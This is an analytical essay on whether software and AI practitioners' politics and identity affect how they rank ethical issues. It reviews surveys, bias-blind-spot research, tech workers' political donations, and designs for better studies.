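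Without such a test, researchers may mistake greater worry for better judgment. Deng and colleagues describe a comparison in which American practitioners feared that big data would reinforce racial and gender inequality, while Chinese practitioners hoped it would narrow income gaps between regions. Their review treats the Chinese practitioners' optimism as a sign of low awareness. That may be right, but the two groups may also have had different products in mind or judged the same risks and benefits differently.

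### What would separate the explanations

Each explanation makes a prediction that at least one of the others does not share.

| Explanation | What should follow if it is right |
|---|---|
| Politics or identity distorts priorities | Where employees see more influence, auditors find more serious problems left waiting behind minor ones |
| Better detection | Reviewing the same product, people who perceive influence find more real problems without more false alarms |
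| Lower threshold | Reviewing the same product, they flag more real problems and more sound features |
| Troubled workplace | Colleagues give similar answers, and the correlation mostly disappears when people at the same company are compared |
| Visible disputes | Reports of issues rise after a public argument although auditors find no new problems |
| Discontent | One employee's report of issues says little about how much influence a colleague perceives |
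| Nothing to prioritise | The correlation shrinks among people who reported at least one issue |
| Habitual agreement | People who perceive influence also say yes to favourable questions about their employer |

An independent audit of each product would help most, because it would show whether people who report more issues work on worse software. But auditors also make mistakes. In *Testability and validity of WCAG 2.0* (Brajnik and colleagues, 2010), 22 experts and 27 non-experts checked four web pages against the standard international accessibility guidelines. The experts missed 32% of the true problems, and 20% of what they reported was mistaken. On about half of the criteria, fewer than 80% of the inspectors agreed on whether a page had passed. Those inspectors had detailed written criteria, which an auditor looking for addictive design or misinformation would mostly lack. A useful audit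 would therefore need several inspectors who work separately and don't know what the employees said.

Researchers could also survey several people at each company and compare one person's report of ethical issues with a colleague's view of political influence. One developer's bad mood cannot directly affect another's answers, so if the correlation remained, it would be much harder to attribute to discontent or a habit of agreeing. The Olson survey is poorly suited to this comparison because its 217 respondents averaged about two per company at most. Colleagues can still share a false impression, particularly after a public argument, so this design works best alongside an audit.

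Repeated surveys would help show whether employees notice political influence or neglected issues first. If the influence leads to neglect, they should notice it some months before the unfixed faults, whereas they should notice the faults first if an argument over a faulty product is what makes them notice politics. Asking the two questions on different days also makes it harder for respondents to match their answers, although Podsakoff and colleagues found that this usually reduced correlations less than asking different people each question.

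Even if political influence came first at a company and neglected faults followed, weak management might have caused both by letting personal views decide priorities and later letting faults accumulate. To separate that from bias, researchers would need a case where the influence changed but the management did not. For example, they could follow several teams under the same managers while only some teams switched to ranking ethical issues by a written procedure, and have auditors check all the teams' products before and after the switch.

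## Do people see the same influence in themselves as in their colleagues?

Practitioners seem readier to see personal influences on their own work than on their colleagues'. In a small survey by researchers in Sweden, most respondents said their own values strongly influenced how they built software. In the Olson survey, two-thirds of respondents denied that employees' identities affect ethical priorities. Psychologists would expect the opposite pattern, because people usually see more bias in others than in themselves. But the two surveys asked about different things, and no published study appears to have asked the same practitioners how politics or identity affects both their own ethical priorities and their colleagues'.

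### What practitioners said about their own values

The Swedish survey was part of *An Empirical Study on Decision-Making Aspects in Responsible Software Engineering for AI* (Rani, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2025), a study of how people who build AI make ethical decisions. The researchers interviewed seven practitioners for 45 to 75 minutes each, collected 51 questionnaire responses, and then discussed their findings with four people who work in AI development.

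The researchers used convenience sampling, recruiting people who were easy to reach. They drew interviewees from their own industry contacts. For the questionnaire, they wrote to people they knew in technology, posted on Reddit, Stack Overflow and LinkedIn, and used snowball sampling, in which participants recruit others. People who choose to answer questions about responsible AI probably care more about ethics than the average developer, so the results may overstate how much values matter to practitioners in general.

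One question asked respondents how their own values had "influenced your approach to Software development or AI software development", and another asked to what extent those values had "significantly" influenced the development of a responsible system. Answers ran from 1 ("Not at all") to 5 ("Extremely"). In answer to the first question, most respondents reported a high level of influence, and most chose 4 or 5 on the second. The paper's text gives no percentages for either. The first question was worded as though values had some influence, which may have discouraged people from choosing "Not at all".

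In a third question, respondents rated how much "conflicting personal values impact team decision-making" in responsible AI development, on a scale from "Negligible impact" to "Substantial impact". They rated the effect as moderate. Answers to a nearly identical question elsewhere in the results were more spread out but still concentrated in the middle.

The answers don't show that these 51 people saw more influence in themselves than in their teams, because the first two questions were about the influence of values and the third was about conflict between them. Five developers who all care deeply about privacy could each rate the influence of their own values at 5 and conflict at 1, because they never disagree.

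In the interviews, a machine learning engineer said that his reason for talking about ethics in AI "purely comes from my personal views". Another engineer said he always put himself in the client's position and thought about how he would want his own data handled. All four people who commented on the findings agreed that personal values guided their decisions, especially on data privacy and client confidentiality. But they had heard the findings first, and Rani and colleagues acknowledge that leading questions may have shaped their responses. Also, few practitioners would be embarrassed to admit that they value privacy and confidentiality.

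### The bias blind spot

The bias blind spot is the tendency to rate oneself as less prone to bias than other people. In *The Bias Blind Spot*, Pronin, Lin and Ross (2002) gave 24 Stanford students descriptions of eight biases, such as taking credit for success but blaming failure on circumstances. The descriptions used words like "tendency" instead of "bias" to avoid putting people on the defensive. On a nine-point scale, the students' average rating was 5.31 for their own susceptibility and 6.75 for the average American's.

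Stanford students could reasonably believe they think more carefully than the average American, so the researchers asked 30 students in the following year's class to compare themselves with their classmates. The students rated themselves 5.05 for bias and their classmates 5.85. The gap was narrower than in the first survey, but still significant overall and for four of the eight biases. In a third survey, of 76 travellers at San Francisco airport, respondents also thought they were less biased than the people around them.

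People did not claim to be better in every way. The second group of students rated themselves slightly worse than their classmates on procrastination, fear of public speaking and underestimating how long tasks take, although this difference could be due to chance. Pronin and colleagues suggest this is because people notice these failings, either at the time or when the deadline passes, whereas most biases leave no noticeable sign.

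The original surveys were small, but their main result held up well in three later replications with 969 participants in Hong Kong and the United States. The combined effect was d = −1.00 (95% confidence interval −1.33 to −0.67), so the average gap between people's ratings of themselves and of others was as large as the standard deviation of those gaps. If the gaps follow a bell curve, about 84% of people rated themselves as less biased than others (derived). Unlike in the original surveys, participants in the replications also rated themselves better than others on procrastination and the other visible failings, but this effect was about a third as large.

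Knowing about a bias does not seem to help people much in seeing it in themselves. In the largest replication, 621 Americans rated their own personalities and then read that people tend to rate themselves too favourably. Only 109 (18%) accepted that objective measures would give them less flattering scores. Some of the other 82% were presumably right, since many people are more dependable or less selfish than average, but it is unlikely that all of them were.

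The review *Humans' Bias Blind Spot and Its Societal Significance* reports that the blind spot begins in childhood, appears across cultures and affects people making decisions in medicine, law, investing and human resources. Software development is not on that list, but there is no obvious reason developers would be immune.

### Why people judge themselves and others differently

One explanation is that people judge themselves by their thoughts and others by their behaviour. Suppose a developer on the loan team from the first section ranks the contact-list upload first. When she asks herself why, she remembers thinking about customers whose friends never agreed to share their phone numbers. She doesn't remember thinking about politics. Her colleague can't see those thoughts. He knows she votes for a libertarian party and has chosen the issue he might expect a libertarian to choose, so he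 suspects a connection.

Ehrlinger, Gilovich and Ross (2005), in *Peering Into the Bias Blind Spot*, tested this account at Cornell University. They asked 127 students to judge whether ratings of a person's intelligence, ethics and other traits were biased, with some judging their own ratings and others judging another student's. Those judging their own ratings reported relying more on looking inward for signs of bias (5.38 against 4.39 on a nine-point scale) and less on general ideas about how people behave (4.60 against 5.74). These are self-reports, but the researchers also had indirect evidence. Participants thought another student's ratings were more biased the further those ratings were from what people would expect (a correlation of 0.39). For their own ratings, the correlation was only 0.09.

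Another explanation is naive realism, the assumption that one sees things as they are and that any reasonable person with the same information would agree. People who assume this can easily attribute disagreement to the other person's bias. *Objectivity in the Eye of the Beholder* (Pronin, Gilovich and Ross, 2004) traces the blind spot to the fact that other people's "actions, judgments, and priorities" sometimes differ from one's own. If this is right, practitioners are likely to suspect political influence mainly when a colleague ranks the issues differently from them. People on a team that agrees on its priorities have no reason to ask where those priorities came from, which may be why many respondents in the Olson survey saw no influence.

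Neither explanation implies that people deny being shaped by their backgrounds. In another of Ehrlinger and colleagues' experiments, 79 students imagined that Cornell was considering whether to stop taking ethnicity into account in admissions and had set up a student panel to advise it. They judged whether a panel member's ethnicity would help or hinder that student in seeing the issue clearly. In the table, positive scores mean it would help and negative scores mean it would hinder.

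| Students making the judgement | White panel member | Minority panel member |
|---|---|---|
| White students | 0.53 | −1.89 |
| Minority students | −2.40 | 2.86 |

White and minority students each thought ethnicity would bias the other group's judgement more than their own group's. Minority students also thought it would give a fellow minority student real insight, while the white students' score for a white panel member did not differ significantly from zero. The researchers found a similar split when varsity and intramural athletes judged each other's views on who should be allowed to use a weight room. They found it again when Jewish, Arab and Muslim students at campus events judged how personal ties affected views of the Israeli-Palestinian conflict.

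In effect, these students interpreted influence as sensitivity in people like themselves and as bias in people on the other side. This makes the answers to Rani and colleagues' questions less surprising. A practitioner can say that her values strongly influence her work without admitting to a bias, and she may well think they improve it. People can therefore have a bias blind spot and still report that their values influence them strongly. The blind spot is harder to reconcile with the Olson survey, in which so many people saw no influence of identity on employees in general.

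### Why practitioners might see less influence in colleagues

People may admit that "values" influence them more readily than they say that "politics" or "identity" influences their colleagues, because "values" sounds like integrity while the other two can sound like prejudice. In *Motivated bias blind spot*, Cruz and Mata (2025) found that how much bias people admit to depends on how desirable the bias is. In *People recognize and condone their own morally motivated reasoning*, Cusimano and Lombrozo (2023) found that people who reasoned towards a morally desirable conclusion recognised that their morals had influenced them and still considered their reasoning ideal. Practitioners may therefore be aware that moral values such as privacy and honesty influence them, and be proud of it.

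Practitioners also describe developers as biased in ways unrelated to politics or identity. For *Cognitive Biases in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026), researchers asked 22 people how often software developers experience various cognitive biases when they program with AI models. None of the biases was rated as "never" occurring, and for eight categories more than half of the answers were "often" or "always". The sample is tiny and the question supplied examples of each bias, but these respondents clearly did not think of developers as impartial.

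Identity and values are also different things. Suppose a developer insists on deleting customers' contact lists because she grew up in a country where the secret police kept files on her family. She might say that both her values and her nationality influenced her work. Or she might say that only her values did, because she thinks any decent person would care about privacy. That second answer is consistent even if she is wrong about where her values came from. Researchers would need to ask about the same characteristic in both questions to show that practitioners contradict themselves.

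People may also judge their colleagues to be less biased because they like them. In the first experiment in *Everyone I Don't Like Is Biased* (Walker and colleagues, 2026), participants thought themselves considerably less biased than the average respondent or someone they knew and disliked, but no less biased than someone they knew and liked. In two further experiments, Democrats and Republicans thought themselves somewhat less biased than members of their own party and much less biased than their opponents. How participants felt about the other person statistically accounted for part of these differences. Similarly, students in a 2002 study by Pronin and colleagues rated one of their parents as less biased than the average American.

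If practitioners mostly like the people they work with, they should see less political bias in their teammates than in strangers. This is another reason answers to the Olson survey may depend on whom respondents pictured. Walker and colleagues' results also suggest that politically divided teams would report more political influence than united ones, even if politics affected priorities equally in both.

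Finally, the two surveys used different methods. Olson and colleagues recruited paid strangers from several continents, whereas Rani and colleagues relied on their own contacts and on volunteers from online forums. Olson and colleagues' scale, from "Definitely not" to "Definitely yes", measured how sure people were that an influence existed, while Rani and colleagues' scale measured how large they thought it was. Someone certain that politics has a slight effect could answer "Definitely yes" on the first scale and 2 out of 5 on the second.

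These differences in wording, samples and scales could explain the whole contrast between the two surveys. Desirability is the explanation with the best experimental support, but those experiments did not involve software teams, and neither survey can show how much it contributed.

### How well people know what influences them

Even if the questions had matched, the answers would be weak evidence of what actually influences practitioners. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Shoppers picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when asked, almost everyone denied that it had mattered. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their own choices much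 as an outsider would, by naming a cause that sounds plausible.

People can plausibly say that their values influenced nearly any ethical decision they made at work. But this implies that they would have acted differently with different values, which no one can observe by looking inward. It is even harder to judge when people's values match their organisation's, as most of Rani and colleagues' respondents said theirs did. If a developer cares about privacy and her company has a strict privacy policy, she may sincerely credit her values for protecting data that the policy would probably have made her protect anyway.

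People can also miss real influences. A sighted developer who ranks the screen-reader fault last may remember thinking only about how few customers it affected. He has no memory of failing to imagine what the app is like for a blind customer, because failing to imagine something isn't an experience. So self-reports can be wrong in both directions, and researchers have no general way to correct them.

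People may also answer general questions differently from specific ones. Ehrlinger and colleagues found that people saw more bias in the kind of ratings or predictions they might make than in ones they had just made. Rani and colleagues asked about respondents' overall approach to development. The same people might have reported less influence if asked about the last three faults they had ranked, because they would have remembered their reasons for each decision. This also matters for the Olson survey, because its questions covered everything an employer developed.

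Researchers can still use self-reports to learn which influences to look for. A practitioner knows whether she raised a concern when nobody else did, what arguments she used and whether she felt torn. She may sometimes even notice her own bias. Ehrlinger and colleagues give the example of a parent umpiring a children's baseball game, who knows how hard it was to call a third strike on his own child. To find out how strong an influence is, researchers need to compare what people say with what they choose.

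### The closest comparisons in software

Sultana, Cavaletto and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Social Identity in Shaping Biases Against Minorities*, asked 253 software engineers both what they had seen others do and what they had done themselves, but the questions were about the treatment of colleagues. The engineers read four short stories. In one, a manager promotes a man over a woman who is more senior and better qualified. A third of respondents (33.2%) said they had witnessed or heard of something similar, but only 7.1% said they had made a similar decision. For a story about a man who gives a female colleague only simple tasks, the figures were 32.8% and 11.8%.

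This apparent blind spot could have other explanations. Many people can witness a single unfair promotion. If 7% of engineers had made such a decision and five different colleagues had noticed each one, about 35% of engineers would be witnesses, even if everyone remembered and reported everything accurately (derived). The researchers also recruited heavily through groups for women and minorities in software, whose members may have had fewer chances to decide on promotions. And some respondents surely concealed decisions they remembered, which is different from not noticing their own bias.

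A few of the people who did admit to such decisions described influences they had not noticed at the time. Of the 19 who explained why they had assigned tasks in a biased way, nine gave reasons that Sultana and colleagues classified as unconscious stereotyping. Reading a story about somebody else may have helped them recognise their own behaviour. The researchers had left the word "bias" out of the stories, partly because people don't always recognise an incident as biased.

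*Evaluation Bias and Epistemic Inequality in Global Software Development* (2026) comes closer to a matched format, since engineers in four countries rated the competence of their own nationality and of the other three. Swedish engineers rated Swedes highest, and Dutch engineers rated the Dutch slightly above Swedes. Both rated Rwandan and Ugandan engineers much lower, but Ugandan engineers also rated Ugandans below the Europeans. People evidently do not always favour their own group, particularly when another group has higher status, so practitioners may not all have the same blind spot about politics or identity. However, the engineers were rating competence rather than ethical priorities, and they rated their nationality as a whole rather than themselves.

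### A study that would match the questions

A better study would ask practitioners to choose which ethical issues to fix before asking them about influence, so that the questions could not affect the choices. Each practitioner could read 20 short cases about invented products. Each case would present two ethical issues of similar seriousness, with time to fix only one, and a campaign group's complaint about one of them. Half of the groups would share the practitioner's politics and half would oppose them, and the researchers would assign groups to cases at random.

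Suppose a practitioner fixes the issue a group complained about in seven of the ten cases where she shares the group's politics, and in five of the ten where she doesn't. Politics then seems to have changed two choices in ten. One person's figure is unreliable, because chance alone could easily move it by two in either direction. The average for 400 people would typically be off by only about 0.1 choices in ten (derived).

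The researchers would then put one question to everybody in the same words: out of ten complaints, how many more would this person act on if they came from a group whose politics he or she shared? Respondents would answer it about themselves, about their teammates and about practitioners with opposing politics. Recruiting whole teams would allow the researchers to compare the answers about teammates with what those teammates had actually chosen. The results might look like this, with invented figures:

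| Person judged | Average estimate | Actual influence | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The respondent | 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 too low |
| Teammates | 1 | 2 | 1 too low |
| Political opponents | 4 | 2 | 2 too high |

With these numbers, practitioners would be wrong about everyone, but in different directions. If the actual influence on respondents were 0.5, they would be right about themselves, and the gap between their estimates for themselves and for others would not be a blind spot. Ratings alone could not distinguish these two results. In *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot*, Mandel, Collins and colleagues (2022) tested three explanations, including the second possibility, that people who claim to be less biased than others really are. Another is that the effect comes partly from how people interpret the conversation with the researcher. Someone asked about herself and then about her opponents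 may assume that the researcher expects two different answers. To check for this, researchers should ask some participants about only one person.

Three changes would help test the explanations for the contrast between the two surveys. The researchers could replace "politics" with "values" in the question for randomly chosen respondents, to see whether people admit to more influence when it sounds more respectable. They could ask how much respondents like each teammate, including those who vote differently, to separate the effect of political disagreement from that of dislike. They could also ask whether the influence made the person's choices better or worse, since someone may accept that politics affects her but deny that it biases her.

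Identity would be harder to study in this way because researchers can choose at random which group makes a complaint, but they cannot randomly make a practitioner blind or an immigrant. They could instead compare the choices of practitioners with similar jobs but different identities, and ask everyone to predict the size of the difference. Invented cases also lack the managers and deadlines of a real project, so as a second check, researchers could ask team members to explain their rankings privately on the day of a planning meeting, while they still remember their reasons, and compare these explanations with the pattern of their choices over several months.

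## Do politics and identity predict which ethical issues people rank first?

Politics and identity both predict only a little about people's ethical priorities. Jakesch and colleagues (2022) made the most direct comparison and found that liberal Americans were more likely than conservatives to put an AI system's fairness before its performance. Women and Black respondents rated most ethical values as more important than other respondents did, but mostly ranked them in the same order. Only about one in nine people in that comparison were practitioners, and no later study appears to have tested whether liberal and conservative practitioners rank ethical issues differently.

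### The politics of technology workers

American technology workers are well to the left of most other employees. Niels Selling and Pontus Strimling, of the Institute for Futures Studies in Stockholm, compared them with workers in other industries in a 2023 article for The Sociological Review. The researchers looked for left-liberal values, meaning support for social equality, economic redistribution and environmental protection, and anti-establishment values, which can include rejecting mainstream media or criticising the two-party system. In the institute's interview about the study, *Unique values among workers in tech*, Selling said that only employees in arts and entertainment were more liberal, and that no other sector's employees were as strongly anti-establishment.

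*Why AI is so alert to racism*, the Institute for Futures Studies' press release for the study, cites technology workers' disproportionate support for Bernie Sanders in 2020 as one piece of evidence. Sanders campaigned against his party's leadership as well as for redistribution, so support for him could reflect either tendency.

Technology leaders are considerably more conservative than their employees. The gap was the fourth largest among 18 sectors, although technology leaders were less conservative than leaders in other sectors. Selling also said that the workers' profession, rather than their companies, explains their unusual politics. If so, a programmer at a bank is probably closer politically to a programmer at Google than to an accountant at Google.

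It is unclear whether left-leaning people choose this work or the work changes their views. Be'ery, Epstein and Sulitzeanu-Kenan study this in *How Do Tech-Workers' Values and Politics Evolve?*, using a German survey that follows the same people from before university into their careers. They also note that European technology workers' values and politics differ from those of American ones, so the American findings may not apply in Europe. Whether the work changes people's views matters here because a job could shape both their politics and their ethical priorities. A data scientist who spends years measuring how models treat different groups might become more liberal and more concerned about fairness, without either change causing the other.

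### Whether employees moved right

Several technology billionaires sided with Donald Trump in 2024 and 2025, which made Silicon Valley as a whole appear to be turning right. Lenny Siegel, a liberal activist and former mayor of Mountain View, told Fortune (2025) that the shift involved only "a handful of people who've gotten the attention".

Employees at several large technology companies donated mostly to Democrats. Elon Musk spent more than $75 million to help elect Trump and other Republicans, but Jones (2024), in *Elon Musk's employees don't share his politics*, found that workers at X, Tesla and SpaceX gave overwhelmingly to Democrats. According to Fox Business' *Tech heavyweights and rank-and-file divided on Trump vs Harris*, Amazon employees and their families had given $1 million to Kamala Harris's campaign and $116,000 to Trump's. At Microsoft, the figures were $1.1 million and $88,000.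 Harris received about 90% of the two-candidate total at Amazon and about 93% at Microsoft (derived).

There may have been a smaller shift. Pardes and Burke (2022) reported in *Big Tech Moves (Slightly) to the Right* that employees of Google, Apple, Amazon and Meta gave a larger share of their donations to conservatives in 2022 than in the two previous election cycles. But their donations had favored Democrats so heavily that a modest change would still leave Democrats with most of the money. The Wall Street Journal, quoted in Political Wire's *Democrats Try to Halt Silicon Valley's Swing to the Right* (2025), put the Democrats' share of donations from the communications and electronics sector at about 80% in the 2024 cycle.

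In 2026, some donations concerned the narrower question of how strictly governments should regulate AI. Pho and Waldron (2026), in *OpenAI workers ditched their boss' politics for Anthropic's*, examined federal filings from January 2025 to June 2026 for the San Francisco news site Mission Local. They found that Anthropic's employees and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, supported the same committees in favour of AI safety regulation. The donations of OpenAI's employees were closer to those of Anthropic's employees than to those of their own bosses. Employees of both companies gave hundreds of thousands of dollars in support of Scott Wiener, a congressional candidate. OpenAI's leaders had opposed his state bill to regulate AI companies.

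Such donations reveal more about ethical priorities than a donation to Harris, because they concern a particular set of harms. They also suggest that a left-right scale could miss some disagreements within AI companies. But donors are the employees who care most about politics, and dollar totals give the largest donors the most weight. None of these records shows whether an employee would fix a screen-reader fault before a privacy fault.

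The closest source for the views of people who may never donate is a mid-2024 survey of 421 developers in Silicon Valley and the surrounding Bay Area. *A New Digital Divide?* (Miklian and Hoelscher, 2025) reports that about 52% called themselves left-leaning or liberal, 22% centrist and 14% right-leaning or conservative, while 12% preferred not to answer. The sample was not random, so these shares are approximate.

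### How Jakesch and colleagues compared priorities

Jakesch and colleagues published their survey in June 2022, a few months before ChatGPT's release, so it is a historical baseline. They asked about 12 responsible AI values. Eleven come from AI ethics guidelines: fairness, privacy, safety, transparency, accountability, autonomy, inclusiveness, dignity, solidarity, sustainability and social good. The researchers added performance, meaning how accurate and useful a system is, because companies often use it to decide whether to release a model.

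They recruited three groups: 743 people who together matched the US census on age, gender, race, region and income; 755 crowdworkers (people paid online for small tasks such as labelling data); and 175 AI practitioners. After removing everyone who failed more than one attention check, they analysed answers from 516, 607 and 140 people respectively.

Respondents chose the five most important values for AI in general. They then considered four systems: one that helps a clinic predict disease, one that helps a bank predict loan repayment, one that matches advertisements to viewers and one that recommends films. For these systems, they rated individual values and chose between pairs of conflicting values.

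| Task | Answers from the US public | How practitioners differed |
|---|---|---|
| Choose five of 12 values | 76% chose safety, and over 60% chose each of performance, privacy and accountability | Chose fairness, inclusiveness, dignity and solidarity more often, and safety and performance less often |
| Rate the importance of a value for one system | Generally rated values very or extremely important | Rated most values lower, especially privacy, safety and performance |
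| Choose between two conflicting values | Mostly put privacy and safety first, but split almost evenly between fairness and performance | Put fairness before performance more often |

In the first two results, practitioners chose fairness more often than the public did but rated it as less important. These can both be true because choosing forces people to compare values with one another and rating does not. A practitioner who rates fairness 4 out of 5 and everything else 3 will choose fairness among her top five, while someone who rates every value 5 has no particular reason to choose it.

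The differences in ratings were also small. After adjusting for respondents' backgrounds, practitioners rated fairness about a quarter of a point lower than the public did on the five-point scale, and accountability about two-fifths of a point lower (derived). Jakesch and colleagues conclude that practitioners find these values less important. Another possibility is that practitioners use the top of the scale less, perhaps because they have seen how hard each value is to put into practice.

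### Politics and the order of values

Liberal-leaning respondents were 10% more likely than conservatives to choose fairness as one of their five values, and 15.5% more likely to put it before performance. They also put fairness before privacy more often, even though they rated privacy as more important than other respondents did.

Fairness and privacy conflict in the loan app from the first section. To compare the model's mistakes on recent immigrants with those on other applicants, the bank has to record who is a recent immigrant. A team that refuses to collect that information protects applicants' privacy, but may never discover that the model treats recent immigrants worse.

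Jakesch and colleagues used regression to separate politics from gender, race, age, education and other characteristics. The results for four characteristics, each compared with otherwise similar respondents, were quite different:

| Characteristic | Effect on ratings | Effect on choices between values |
|---|---|---|
| Leaning liberal | Privacy and fairness higher | Fairness before performance, and fairness before privacy |
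| Being a woman | All seven values higher | Safety before transparency |
| Being Black | Privacy, safety, performance and fairness higher | Safety before autonomy |
| Having experienced discrimination | Performance lower | Fairness before privacy, and autonomy before safety |

Women rated both fairness and performance higher than men did, and by the same amount, so they were no more likely than men to choose one over the other. If the women on the loan team resembled these respondents, they might ask for more time to fix all three faults but agree with the men about which to fix first.

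Experiencing discrimination was not linked to putting fairness before performance. This complicates standpoint theory, the view that social position affects what a person can know and that people in some positions can see what is hidden from others. Reporting discrimination correlated only weakly with being Black (0.16) and hardly at all with being a woman (0.04), so the researchers were right to treat it as a separate characteristic.

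Some of the smaller effects may be due to chance. The researchers tested 11 personal characteristics against each of the five pairs of conflicting values, for a total of 55 tests. Eight gave a p-value below 0.05, and two or three would be expected by chance alone (derived). The effect of politics on the choice between fairness and performance is among the more reliable, with a p-value below 0.01.

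Even this effect would not help much in predicting an individual's choice. Suppose the 15.5% difference means percentage points, there are equal numbers of liberals and conservatives, and half of the combined group chooses each value. Guessing that every liberal would choose fairness and every conservative performance would then be correct about 58% of the time (derived), compared with 50% for random guessing.

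The kind of product mattered more than political leaning. Answers about the clinic's system leaned more towards performance than answers about the bank's, by 0.378 on the researchers' scale. The effect of political leaning was 0.226, apparently for the whole distance from most conservative to most liberal. All the characteristics together, including the product, explained only 8% of the variation in this choice, and between about 3% and 15% in the other choices and ratings. People with the same politics, gender, race and education still disagreed a great deal.

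### How far these results apply to practitioners

Politics accounts for some of the difference in ethical priorities between practitioners and the public. In the sample, 52% of practitioners called themselves liberal, compared with 26% of the public. Jakesch and colleagues estimate that this political difference explains about 27% of the gap between the two groups' views of fairness.

A rough calculation shows why the figure isn't higher. There were 26 more liberals per 100 practitioners than per 100 members of the public. If each of these additional liberals was ten percentage points more likely to choose fairness, that would add at most about 2.6 people per 100 who chose it (derived). So even when a workforce has twice the public's share of liberals, politics may make only a small difference to its priorities. The remaining 73% of the difference must have other causes, such as training,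 working culture or how the researchers recruited practitioners.

Differences in gender and race between the two samples also explain some of practitioners' lower ratings, about 15% by the researchers' estimate. Women were 40% of practitioners and 52% of the public, while Black respondents were 2.2% and 15%. But 2.2% of 140 practitioners is about three people, so the survey provides almost no evidence about the priorities of Black practitioners.

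The estimates for politics have a similar weakness, because Jakesch and colleagues calculated them from all three groups combined. They show how liberal and conservative Americans differ, but the differences may not be the same among practitioners. Shared training and work experience could bring practitioners' priorities closer together despite their politics. Their priorities could also be further apart if working on AI every day has led them to think through what their politics implies for it.

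Miklian and Hoelscher's survey gives some support to the first possibility. Liberal developers emphasised technology's harms more, while conservatives were slightly more sceptical of its benefits, sometimes because they feared that platforms censor people. But the two groups answered many questions similarly. For example, 79% of liberals and 74% of conservatives agreed that chief executives' worldviews influence products. Centrists stood out more than either group, with over half neutral or unsure about whether technology influences democracy, compared with fewer than 20% of developers who leaned left or right.

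However, only about 59 of the 421 respondents were conservatives, so a real difference of ten percentage points between liberals and conservatives could easily go undetected (derived). The questions were also mainly about technology and democracy, so developers who gave similar answers might still have disagreed about whether to fix a privacy fault before an accessibility fault.

Recruitment is another reason for caution. Of Jakesch and colleagues' 175 practitioners, 156 answered an open call on Twitter and the other 19 came from mailing lists at a large technology company. A call to take a survey on AI values probably attracted people who already followed debates about AI ethics, and who may care more about fairness than the average machine learning engineer does. The sample was 52% liberal, which matches Miklian and Hoelscher's figure for Silicon Valley, but the respondents could still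 have been unusually interested in ethics.

### Why privacy usually comes first

Privacy ranks high in nearly every comparison. Most respondents in all three of Jakesch and colleagues' groups put it before both performance and fairness, and it was the most common subject when practitioners in the Olson survey described ethical issues at work. *Ethics Practices in AI Development* (Baldwin, Ghanavati and Woersdoerfer, 2025) reports a larger and more recent survey, conducted in August and September 2024, of 414 people who work in AI, from 43 countries. About three-quarters of them had helped develop AI products. Among the principles this group considered in their work, data protection and privacy came first, transparency came second, and democracy and the rule of law came last.

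Baldwin and colleagues suggest that privacy has been part of computing for longer than other principles and is more tangible. In the loan app, for example, a developer can look at the code, see that it uploads the customer's contacts and remove the upload. But to fix the model's unfairness, the team must first agree on a measure of fairness, then collect the data to calculate it.

European respondents considered privacy more than North Americans did, which Baldwin and colleagues attribute to Europe's treatment of privacy as a fundamental right and to the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's main privacy law. Companies also have commercial reasons to care about privacy. Among respondents without experience of developing AI, 45% said privacy and security concerns limited their company's use of it, and some mentioned customers' data or the risk of exposing trade secrets.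 Protecting privacy can therefore protect the company too, whereas a manager with few disabled customers may see making an app accessible as only a cost.

Many companies also employ security and privacy specialists, whose job is to raise data protection issues whatever their own politics. In the survey, these specialists were among the least familiar with most of the ethical principles, but privacy was an exception.

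Practitioners may consider privacy more often than any other issue without thinking it matters most. Nearly every product handles personal data, but few obviously affect the rule of law. A developer of a photo-editing app might think democracy is extremely important but never have a reason to bring it up at work.

Baldwin and colleagues also found that women with experience developing AI were more familiar than men with all the principles, and this difference in overall familiarity remained significant after a strict correction for multiple tests. Women were also about 13% more likely to say they considered the principles in their work. As in Jakesch and colleagues' survey, the difference covered the whole list, which suggests that women pay more attention to ethics in general without necessarily ranking the issues differently.

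Miklian and Hoelscher report no particular gender differences, but about 78% of their respondents were men. With so few women, their survey could again miss a difference of ten percentage points (derived), so its result only weakly contradicts the other two surveys.

Some of the strongest predictors in Baldwin and colleagues' survey were close to political opinions. The researchers used a statistical method to select the most useful predictors of how often people considered ethical principles at work. From 150 candidates, including age, education and job role, it selected three: familiarity with the principles, familiarity with the US executive order on AI safety, and a positive view of AI regulation. Together these explained 40% of the variation among respondents whose answers the researchers had held back to test the model.

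The third predictor, views on regulation, is political, so it is a hint that politics matters among practitioners as well as among the public. But opinions about AI regulation are a poor measure of general political outlook. A libertarian might support a privacy law that a socialist considers useless. The influence could also run the other way, if dealing often with ethical issues convinces practitioners that regulation is needed. And respondents were asked how often they considered ethics, so even a strong link would not show which issues supporters of regulation put first.

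### Reasons behind the rankings

In *From Values to Frameworks*, Roberts and Zarrin (2025) tested whether practitioners use values to decide what to do, as surveys of values assume. They interviewed 11 people who develop, market or sell AI agents, which are systems that pursue goals with little human supervision. The interviewees worked through dilemmas designed to set Jakesch and colleagues' 12 values against one another. Most rarely mentioned the values and instead talked about the law, company policy or business.

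One dilemma concerned an agent that assigns jobs to field workers. It favours people who accept irregular hours, and so gives more work to men, younger workers and people without children. Another concerned a sales agent whose tactics were pushy but legal. The researchers sorted the answers to these and similar problems into three ways of reasoning:

| Way of reasoning | Main considerations | Example from the interviews |
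|---|---|---|
| Customer-centred | The law, business results and the customer's right to choose | A software engineer held that responsibility lies with the people who use a tool |
| Design-centred | Technical safeguards and human oversight | Another software engineer wanted a person to make every final decision |
| Ethics-centred | Moral duties beyond what the law or the company requires | A product manager said, "It doesn't need to be illegal to be wrong" |

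Most interviewees stuck to one way of reasoning for most of the dilemmas. Technical staff tended to use design-centred reasoning, while product and project managers were split between customer-centred and ethics-centred reasoning. If that pattern is real, a person's job influences how they approach an ethical problem but doesn't fully determine it, since people with the same job reasoned differently. Politics or identity might explain some of the remaining difference, but the interview template recorded only people's roles and whether they worked with AI agents.

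The study is small and its categories are uncertain. The paper quotes an engineering manager as an example of design-centred reasoning but later describes the same person as consistently customer-focused. It also acknowledges that many answers could fit more than one category and recommends that several people sort the answers in future studies.

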